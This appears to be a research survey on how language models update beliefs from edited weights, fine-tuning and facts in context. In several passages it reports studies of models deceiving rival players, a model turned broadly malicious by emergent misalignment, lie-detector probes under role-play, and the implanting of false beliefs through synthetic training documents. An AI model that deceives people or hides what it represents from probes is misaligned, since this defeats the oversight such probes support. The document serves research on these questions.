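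This fits results from editing models' weights. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited two models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Both models then completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across the consequences tested in RippleEdits, the similarity between two facts' gradients predicted fairly well whether editing one would also update the other.

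A converse swaps the two parties in a relation, so that "Dana is Lee's child" becomes "Lee is Dana's parent". The two sentences are true under the same conditions, so their gradients should be identical. Chang and colleagues show that a model could in principle satisfy both this condition and the one for negation. Its gradients would have to represent the pair of people separately from the relation between them, so that negation flips the sign of only the relation part. The measured value of +0.85 suggests that current models' gradients do not have this structure.

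Composition, which chains facts together, is harder. "Dana lives in Portland" and "Portland is in Oregon" together give "Dana lives in Oregon", so an update that handles composition must at least handle claims of the form "p and q". Suppose that a rule F combines the gradients of p and q into the gradient of "p and q", and that F is bilinear, which implies that reversing the sign of either input reverses the sign of the output. Write g for the gradient of p. The proof is short:

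- "p and p" means the same as p, so F(g, g) = g.
- "Not p and not p" means the same as "not p", whose gradient is −g, so F(−g, −g) = −g.
- Because F is bilinear, the two minus signs cancel, so F(−g, −g) = F(g, g) = g.

So g = −g, which is possible only if g is zero, and no small update can change a claim whose gradient is zero.

The weak point of the proof about composition is the assumption that makes F bilinear. It requires that if the changes to several claims always cancel out, they still cancel after "and q" is added to each claim. Changes to "p" and "not p" always cancel, so changes to "p and q" and "(not p) and q" would have to cancel too. But if the scores are probabilities, the scores of those last two claims add up to the probability of q, so a coherent reasoner breaks the assumption as soon as it becomes more confident of q. The measured gradients for negation are therefore better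 evidence than the proof.

Chang and colleagues call their requirement deliberately strong because it asks for correct behavior under every possible small update. Their result means that the usual kind of update cannot guarantee coherence, but a well-chosen update, or a long series of them, might still achieve it. None of this applies directly to a fact in a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

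### How far the weights are to blame

Richer training can lead models to apply facts stored in their weights across many tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, through a persuasive system prompt, by editing selected weights, or by fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents written as if the fact were true. They then tested the models on tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and fine-tuned models usually applied the fact, except when it was blatantly false. The model with edited weights did poorly.

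This counts against the idea that learning through weights is inherently narrow. It is consistent with the milder claim that training documents need to spell out a fact's consequences, since the researchers generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, which included some of the implications.

In the same experiments, the prompted model often abandoned the false fact when a second model argued against it over four turns, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it. More training can partly change this. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. When they then asked simple questions about new false facts given in the prompt, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The model still abandoned facts under pressure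 more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

Some apparent failures to learn are failures to retrieve. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries through sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly, but it got 0.0% right when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:". A second model, which had first seen other countries' capitals in five formats, got 97.7% of the list items right after identical training on the new capitals. Neither model had trained on the list format. How well a model can retrieve a fact from its weights in a new format thus depends partly on what it practiced before learning the fact.

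### Where facts in context fall short

The results for the held-out categories in the hierarchy fit this view least well. For each of these categories, the documents gave only its parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. Context barely helped with this task, which is similar to what an assistant faces when it learns one new fact about Dana.

It is unclear whether Gemini failed to find the single relevant sentence or failed to reason from it. Lampinen and colleagues noticed that documents interfered with one another as the prompt grew, so for their largest data sets they included only one in eight documents. If they did this for the hierarchy, they may have left out some sentences that the held-out categories depended on. Unfamiliar words also seem to make a long prompt harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, accuracy in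 context dropped substantially.

The invented words limit the evidence in another way, because Gemini has no stored knowledge that contradicts the claim that femp are more dangerous than glon. Real updates often have to displace an old belief. The documents were also consistent with one another, whereas Dana's assistant has two addresses in its context, one of them out of date.

The ability to reason from context depends on the training data. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented relations and left out the reverses of some of them. The models scored close to zero on those reverses. When the researchers retrieved the relevant training document and put it in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the models reversed the relations very well, but only if the training data included documents that showed a relation and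 its reverse together. Without such documents, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%. A model might therefore be good at the kinds of inference that its training texts often spell out and poor at others, even when the prompt contains every fact it needs.

If the view is right, models should fail less often when the context contains only the relevant facts and nothing in their stored knowledge contradicts them. The recent facts in RippleEdits came fairly close to these conditions, and GPT-3 still missed most of their logical consequences, though probably often by abstaining. The MEME benchmark includes a test that supplies only the relevant facts, and experiments with counterfactual premises show what happens when the premises contradict stored knowledge. If current models still missed simple consequences of a single fact that doesn't contradict their stored knowledge, it would be hard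 to attribute the failures to retrieval or the weights.

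## The case that a model has no single set of beliefs

The first two views disagree about how far a new fact spreads through a model's beliefs, but both assume that the model has a single set of beliefs. That assumption may be wrong. Language models learn from text by many authors who contradict one another, and predicting how a text continues means working out what its author would say. What a model treats as true may therefore depend on the role and topic that the context suggests.

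Suppose a message says that Dana has moved away from Seattle, but her calendar is still full of Seattle appointments. "Where does Dana live?" looks like a request to check the message, so the natural reply is to repeat what it says. A request to plan her Monday commute looks more like the many requests for Seattle traffic advice in the model's training data. If the two answers come from separate habits like these, it is misleading to call a Seattle commute plan a partial update, because the term assumes a believer who accepted the move but failed to think it through.

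### Agents and simulators

In 2024, Hase and colleagues asked whether a language model is more like an agent with beliefs or a simulator that reproduces what various agents would say. On the simulator account, only the simulated characters have beliefs. An edit to the weights such as "The Space Needle is in London" does not specify a speaker or context, so it is unclear whose beliefs it should change. The edit may then seem to disappear when a different text leads the model to simulate another character.

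Hase and colleagues also give the main objection. Developers train chatbots further on human ratings, which reward truthful answers and discourage contradictions, and some researchers argue that this training is enough for a model to have its own beliefs. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account that combines the two ideas, in which early training teaches a model a range of characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that account is right, Dana's assistant could have a fairly unified set of beliefs while it stays in character.

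The simulator argument is also weaker for facts given in context than for edits to the weights. A message about Dana's move comes from a sender in a conversation, and that same conversation sets the role in which the model answers the next question. Anyone who attributes the bad commute plan to a change of role has to identify what changed the role between the two questions.

### A test against a Bayesian ideal

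Even someone with a single, consistent set of beliefs would not always know what to conclude from a new fact. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should affect the probability that it is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. If they split into two camps, the average of their estimates can be a number that none of them accepts.

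Hase and colleagues built their artificial world from Wikidata to avoid this problem, so that they could calculate the right probabilities exactly. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) that contained 100,000 true facts mixed with noise. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

The Bayesian model worked by counting. Suppose an edit changes where Arthur Green studied, and with it his likely occupation. The probability that he has a given job is then

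P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all the schools. P(job | school) comes from the records of everyone who attended that school, and P(school) is the updated probability that Green did. The formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with many schools in place of A and not A. The edit counted as 1,000 new observations, or as however many it took to raise the new school's probability to 0.95.

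The researchers generated 5,000 test cases. The table covers the cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as what Green's occupation is.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: agreement with the Bayesian answer | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject: agreement | 97% | 1% |
| Same kind of dependent fact about another subject: agreement | 98% | 98% |
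| Error in the probability of a claim's complement | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The bottom row supports the third view, because the model's probabilities were inconsistent even before the edit, so there was no coherent set of beliefs to update. The other rows look like a purely local update. A change of role cannot explain them, because the corpus contained random noise but no authors with views of their own for the model to simulate. The model's small size may be part of the explanation. It memorized sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", apparently without learning what those words mean, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

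### Answers that flip during a conversation

The most striking evidence on facts in context comes from the internal representations of a much larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), were about the subject of a particular conversation. They balanced each set so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

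They gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and again followed by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from nonfactual ones, and tested it on the rest. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with higher scores for answers that look more factual. The margin score for a set of questions is

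margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ the nonfactual one. If the probe scores the factual answer at 2 and the other at −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores trade places, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few sample exchanges, the margin for generic questions turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the true one. For the main experiments, they therefore trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that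 it had to rely on a direction in the activations that tracked the true answers in both.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why this control matters. In a simple game, Jayabahu rewarded a model for telling a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true answer and the rewarded answer were always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could not distinguish the two. On conversations with rivals, it ranked the answers almost perfectly backward, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A reversed score therefore does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

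Lampinen and colleagues used the improved probe on Gemma while replaying two conversations to it as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers followed a similar pattern.

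| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than the consciousness results, because the right answers about a language model's consciousness are disputed. Gemma's activations changed even when it had not written the conversation, and the researchers saw much the same flip when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The flip was somewhat smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version barely changed.

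The changes were easy to reverse. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the readings partway back toward the facts. Stories moved the readings much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name had somewhat more.

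Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. The swings in the argument fit that reading well, because a debater's knowledge does not change each time the other side speaks. Other models' stated views also shift in long conversations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift for GPT-5 after ten rounds of discussion.

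The experiment provides less evidence about logical consequences. Lampinen and colleagues chose questions they expected the conversation to affect, and did not separate claims stated in the conversation from claims that only followed from them. Gemma may have inferred new answers from what it had read, or it may have switched to the stock answers of a believer in chakras, all of which it could have learned in training. The second would look like a thorough update even though the model had inferred nothing. The drop from 90.0% to 63.3% on identity questions is a hint that the change spread, because a god is presumably not a language model, but that drop could also be part of the role.

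### Playing a role without believing it

The opposite-day control separates the truth from an answer the user asked for, but not from what a character would think, because none of the probe's training examples had the model playing a character with false beliefs. Gemma may still have represented the truth about chakras in a way this probe could not detect.

Two other papers suggest that models often keep such a record. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, but a newly designed probe could still separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested it on false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether"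 transmits light. When prompted with a description of a character, the model always identified itself as that character, but its internal representation of truth changed little.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models to play the characters. They compared these models with one that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They measured how far each kind of training moved the probe's scores for false claims, on a scale where 0 is its average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. They also challenged the models on the claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

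| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The malicious model's claims were different, and the shift given for it is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, where the effect was largest. Models trained on sample answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character. For example, a model could go on speaking as Darwin after giving up the aether. This is some evidence against the idea that the role determines the belief.

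These results are hard to reconcile with the flips in Gemma, but the model, probes and prompts were all different. A description of Darwin gives the model a persona to adopt, whereas the chakra conversation included many specific claims about chakras in the model's own turns. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

### Belief as a matter of degree

A model could lack a perfectly unified set of beliefs and still have beliefs worth measuring. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

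- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly marks true claims as true.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the probability rules, gives the same reading when a sentence is reworded, and also covers compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
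- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write, so altering it changes the output as a change of belief would.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that classified over 80% of common facts correctly, but only 40% to 60% once they added sentences with "not". The probe had picked up some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

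The Gemma experiment counts mainly against uniformity. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, if the direction that represents truth flips with the subject matter, reading it requires a different decoding scheme for each subject. After the chakra conversation, a researcher would have to reverse the reading for claims about chakras but not for claims about sound in space. Herrmann and Levinstein add that better theories of where to look could restore a useful kind of uniformity, so a rule that predicted the flips would help. The experiment also seems to cast doubt on use. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction, active just before the model answers. Pushing Gemma along this direction made it more likely to answer yes to chakra questions when no conversation came before them, but more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation.

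Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards apply to a model at one moment. They don't cover how its beliefs should change during a conversation, so a model that ignored the news about Portland could still score well on all four.

Slocum and colleagues come closer to testing updates. They measure what they call belief depth by generality (whether the model applies a new fact in related tasks), robustness (whether it keeps the fact under scrutiny and argument), and internal representation (whether it represents the fact the way it represents things it already knows). Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Prompted and fine-tuned facts both did well on generality. But when the researchers told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, it became much less likely to stand by the prompted facts and only slightly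 less likely to stand by the fine-tuned ones.

In the representation test, standard truth probes rated most of the false facts as true and the original facts as false after either treatment, except where the new fact was absurd. A stricter test searched a smaller model's activations for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected nearly all the falsehoods except the most plausible fine-tuned ones, though a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. The standard probes' ratings therefore changed when a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B that a claim was true, but in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment they hardly changed when a prompt told the same model to play someone who believed a claim. The comparison is loose because the claims and the probes differed, but it suggests that models distinguish learning a fact from playing a role.

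Slocum and colleagues also found cases that fit the third view. A model fine-tuned to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Other researchers have measured how far a model is from having coherent beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities rarely satisfied the formal rules exactly but generally needed only modest adjustments to do so. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best reply to the third view so far. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, they used 16 prompts, which asked for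 probabilities, decisions or bets. They then tested whether a single number z, the model's degree of belief, could account for all the responses. For a yes/no decision, their formula was

log-odds of deciding yes = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend on the prompt but not on the case. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

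A capable model's probabilities, decisions and bets seem to have a common source, at least when they concern the same claim in the same context. But Smolin and Wilder did not test whether a model's belief about one claim is consistent with its beliefs about others, which is the kind of consistency that partial updates lack. They also found that beliefs shifted meaningfully as a model reasoned, so in some cases it makes more sense to attribute a belief to one running conversation than to the model as a whole.

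### Telling a change of role from a failed inference

The third view is easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a contradiction by attributing each half to a different character. Anyone who uses it needs evidence, beyond the contradiction itself, that the model changed roles. In Dana's case, a researcher could vary the role and the difficulty of the inference separately.

| Test | If the role changed | If an inference failed |
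|---|---|---|
| Ask about Dana's state, route and departure time in one role | All three answers fit one city | Later steps are more likely to be wrong |
| Ask for the same commute plan in another role | The plan may change | The plan stays wrong |
| Supply the missing steps without changing the role | Little improvement | The plan improves |
| Ask the model to drop any pretense and say where Dana lives | The answer may change | The model still says Portland |

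Slocum and colleagues ran a version of the last test. They told a model to pretend a false fact was true, and it did well on ordinary questions about the fact but badly once they told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. The third test is harder to run without a confound, because asking the model to reason step by step may itself put it in a more careful role. Lampinen and colleagues raise a similar worry that any of their own questions might have shifted the role Gemma was playing.

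A more direct test would combine Smolin and Wilder's method with the probability standard. A researcher could use many prompts within one role to estimate a model's degrees of belief that Dana lives in Portland and that her commute crosses Lake Washington, then do the same in another role. If the two estimates fit the model's conditional probabilities within each role but differ between roles, the model has several sets of beliefs, and the bad plan came from the wrong one. If they don't fit even within one role, changing roles cannot be the whole explanation.

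## Whether a new fact combines with stored knowledge

The question "If Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower stand?" is slightly reworded from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025). To answer it, a model must combine the prompt's premise that Paris is in Italy with its stored knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Planning Dana's commute also requires both sources, because the message gives the city and the model's knowledge of the map is stored in its weights.

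The three views make different predictions. If models update only the stated fact, they should still say the tower is in France. If they reason well from facts in context, they should say it is in Italy. If they have no single set of beliefs, their answers should vary with the wording of the question and the role it suggests.

To answer the question, the model has to override its stored belief that Paris is in France and retrieve its belief that the tower is in Paris. A correct answer doesn't prove that it did both, because "Italy" is the only country in the prompt and the model could have copied it. Two similar questions from Yamin and colleagues detect this copying.

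| Question | Model ignores the premise | Model copies from the premise | Model combines both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower be? | France | Italy | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | French | Spain | Spanish |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower be? | France | Canada | France |

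Only a model that combines the facts gets all three right.

### Whales and belly buttons

An early test of this skill, *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), used true premises and a much simpler language model, RoBERTa, from 2019. The researchers trained it to label statements as true or false. It wrongly denied that a whale has a belly button. When the researchers added to the prompt that mammals have belly buttons, it gave the right answer, although the prompt didn't mention that whales are mammals.

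On a test set of 1,289 such statements, half of them true, the model scored 65.2% with no added facts. It scored 88.8% when the prompt gave the rule about the larger category, and 99.7% when the prompt also gave the category. The researchers then checked whether the model had the stored beliefs each answer required, for example that a whale is a mammal and not a fish. With the rule alone, the model scored 99.7% when those beliefs were all correct and 13.0% when they were all wrong. So nearly all of its errors came from mistaken stored beliefs rather than from a failure to combine a correct belief with the new rule.

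The model had to learn this skill, however. Half of the training examples left out the category, and a model trained without such examples answered "false" whenever the prompt omitted it. A second version practiced recalling facts and reasoning from text only as separate tasks. The added rules raised its score from 65.4% to 79.1%. The rules in both tests were true, so the model rarely had to override anything it knew about mammals.

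### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested larger models, using premises that could be false. They told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about causes, so guessing scores 50%. The premise could reinforce the model's stored knowledge, add to it, contradict it or have nothing to do with the question. The four setups were GPT-4o with a plain prompt, GPT-4o with a chain of thought, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples, and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking.

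| Scenario | Premise | Question | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Adding | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicting | Excessive rain causes desert expansion | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
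| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; nearly 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than other GPT-4o versions |

If a model scored 60% to 75% by knowing some of the answers and guessing the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it knew only 20% to 50% of them.

The adding scenario is hard to reconcile with the view that models reason well from context, because it puts a single relevant fact directly before the question and no stored fact flatly contradicts it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the new fact may still conflict mildly with a model's stored knowledge, which probably implies that rain has no effect on whether children eat vegetables. One of their prompts for generating premises, apparently the one for this scenario, requests a "strange" effect that should not normally follow from the cause and gives "Obesity -> Warm Weather" as an example.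 Such a premise adds to the model's stored knowledge but also conflicts somewhat with it.

Yamin and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. One is ignoring the context, as when a model is told that Paris has moved to Italy but still places the Eiffel Tower in France. The other is over-following the context, as when a model is told that New York has moved to Canada and places the Eiffel Tower there too. GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed worst when the premise contradicted stored knowledge, which suggests that they tended to ignore the premise.

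The score near 50% doesn't measure how often they did so. If the premise changed the right answer from "no" to "yes" in every contradicting question, as it does in the one about cacti, a model that always ignored the premise would score 0%, and a score of 50% would mean that the premise changed about half of the answers. But if the right answer to half of the questions was "no" with or without the premise, a model could score 50% by ignoring every premise. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as oscillating between stored and contextual facts, so the premise probably had some effect.

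### When a small model learns to copy

Developers train commercial models to state facts accurately, and Yamin and colleagues suspected that this makes the models less likely to accept false premises. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers, which have the same basic design as larger language models, on facts about an invented world, each linking two entities through a relation. Training continued until the models could chain pairs of facts that never appeared chained in the training data.

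The researchers then fine-tuned these models on questions with a counterfactual premise. In a third of the questions, the premise changed the first link in the chain, such as when Paris moves to Spain and the question is about its language. In another third, it changed the second link, as in the question about Paris and Italy. In the rest, it changed neither link, such as when New York moves to Canada.

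The small models mostly relied too heavily on the context. Early in fine-tuning, they learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which is the right answer whenever the premise changes the second link. They never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise. Fine-tuning did not harm the models in general, since they quickly reached 100% on a new task that required writing out the steps of ordinary two-step questions.

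Accuracy was much higher when the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, approaching 100% even on the type of question the model answered least accurately. A transformer can therefore learn when to override a stored fact and when to keep it, at least in a world with single-word entities and chains of two facts. What a model practiced during its original training also made a large difference for the reversed relations in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

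### Do the questions have right answers?

GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have scored poorly partly because some questions are ambiguous. For example, if excessive rain made deserts expand, there might be more cacti, because cacti grow in deserts. But too much water rots their roots, and many deserts have no native cacti. Either an increase or no increase is a defensible answer, depending on which of these facts the model kept.

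The way Yamin and colleagues generated the questions probably produced more such cases. They prompted a language model to write chains of events and, for contradicting premises, asked for an effect opposite to the real one, such as "Obesity -> Weight Loss". If the next link runs from weight loss to lower blood pressure, it is unclear whether obesity now lowers blood pressure, because the premise gives obesity a new effect without cancelling the other ways in which it raises blood pressure. They describe a contradicting premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, but when they pose the question, they only tell the model to assume the new link. They also don't report checking the answer key by hand.

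The effects of fine-tuning are consistent with this criticism. Training on worked examples raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise added to stored knowledge, but barely helped when the premise contradicted it. This could be because stored knowledge is hard to override, or because an inconsistent answer key gave the model no reliable pattern to learn.

The near-chance scores look unusual beside other results. With false facts in its prompt, the much older GPT-3 got most of RippleEdits' two-step questions right, and GPT-4o did fairly well on MQuAKE's multi-step questions. Those questions ask for a definite answer, such as a name or a country. Cohen and colleagues also checked that the models knew the stored facts involved, while Yamin and colleagues don't describe doing so. GPT-5 is unlikely to lack a skill that GPT-3 had, so the causal questions probably add some difficulty of their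 own.

### Overriding without retrieval

Putting every premise in the prompt lets a test isolate whether a model can override its stored knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) compares logical problems whose conclusions agree with common knowledge to similar problems whose conclusions contradict it. The paper's own benchmark, CounterLogic, uses hierarchies such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and in some problems all cats are Siamese cats.

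Eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, attempted CounterLogic and five other sets of problems. They averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't, even though they were told to rely only on the premises. Adding intermediate steps did not noticeably widen the gap, so the models weren't simply losing track of long arguments.

The form of the argument mattered more. The gap was minimal for modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B", and for hypothetical syllogism, which chains "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". It exceeded 30 points for disjunctive syllogism, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A", and for destructive dilemma, which also relies on negation.

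Yamin and colleagues' questions chain two causes, so they most resemble hypothetical syllogisms. If models can override stored knowledge fairly well in arguments of that form, something else must explain the fall from 90% or more to about 50%. The models may have trouble retrieving the second cause from memory, or the questions may be unclear. The comparison is loose because causal claims do not chain as reliably as "if … then" statements.

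Joishy and colleagues also tried asking the models, before each problem, whether the conclusion was believable in the real world. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The question added no premises, so the models must already have been able to solve more of the problems than they did. This result is hard to reconcile with a purely local update, and it suggests that a model benefits from stating what it believes separately from what follows from the premises.

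Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar content as well as old beliefs. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell by up to 15.7% when invented names and numbers replaced real ones in a document, but the wrong answers were rarely the memorized ones. Models have much less trouble restating false data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found that sentences models wrote from counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than sentences they wrote from true data.

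### Supposing something and being told it

Yamin and colleagues' prompts begin with "Assume that", but Dana's message reports something that has happened. The difference can change the right answer. If a reliable newspaper reported that Paris had become part of Italy, a reader would conclude that the Eiffel Tower was now in Italy too. But if Paris had always been Italian, the tower might not exist, because Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a French world's fair. Answering "it might never have been built" arguably reflects more careful reasoning about the supposition than answering "Italy".

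The wording of the prompt also affects which source a model relies on. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models false statements about 450 facts, such as who directed a film. When a false statement came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In a smaller experiment, all five models followed the statement nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but only 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

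This is weak evidence that a model has no single set of beliefs, because a person with perfectly consistent beliefs would also answer differently if told to set the document aside. Large changes in response to wording that should make no difference would be stronger evidence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found something close to this. Both the phrasing of the question and unrelated prose could substantially change how far a model relied on its memory.

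Yamin and colleagues' plain prompt is ambiguous. It instructs the model to assume the premise, but also asks what one event "logically" causes and invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context. A model could reasonably interpret this as allowing real-world knowledge to override the premise. Repeating the experiment with the premises written as news reports would show how much the wording affected the results.

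*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared introducing the same information with "Here is something else you learned" and with "Someone said that". Neither wording presented it as a supposition. In 13 of 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first wording moved the model's probability for a related claim 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points further in the expected direction. A smaller change after hearsay may be sensible, since the speaker could be wrong.

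### Facts from after training

Stored knowledge should interfere less with facts from after a model's training cutoff. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about dated events. Models received passages that supported either the true answer or an invented one, and could also use their own knowledge.

| Questions answered with the invented answer | Events before the training cutoff | Events after the training cutoff |
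|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.1 rejected many false passages about older events, and it could answer questions about most of those events correctly without help. For events after its cutoff, it accepted true and false passages at similar rates. A model with nothing stored about an event has little basis for doubting a fluent report of it. When the passage about a post-cutoff event was true, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer 86.9% of the time.

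Instructions had a large effect here too. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check whether the passage was reliable but to answer from it, its use of invented answers about older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. The instruction to answer from the passage seems to have outweighed the one to check it.

Language models accept a passage about a recent event more easily than they update a fact that has changed. A model seldom has an older answer stored for a question such as whom a president nominated in a given month. But when a country gets a new leader, the model has the previous leader stored, along with many facts that depend on who is in office. Researchers disagree about how easily context can correct such changeable facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) examines two earlier data sets, DynamicQA and MuLan, that led to opposite conclusions on this question.

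FutureBench contains only direct questions, so a model could pass by copying from the passage. To test whether a model combines a new fact with stored knowledge, a researcher could report a change of leader and ask where the new leader went to school, after checking that the model already knows the answer. A second question about an unaffected country would identify a model that applies the report too broadly.

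### Newer models

Jhang's experiment includes some of the most recent models in this area of research and requires a mild form of combination. In one example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The text doesn't explain what people do at such a festival, so the model has to supply that itself. Across the 15 configurations, the new sentences moved probabilities in the direction that human annotators expected, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. These are everyday inferences, with no firmly stored fact for the model to override.

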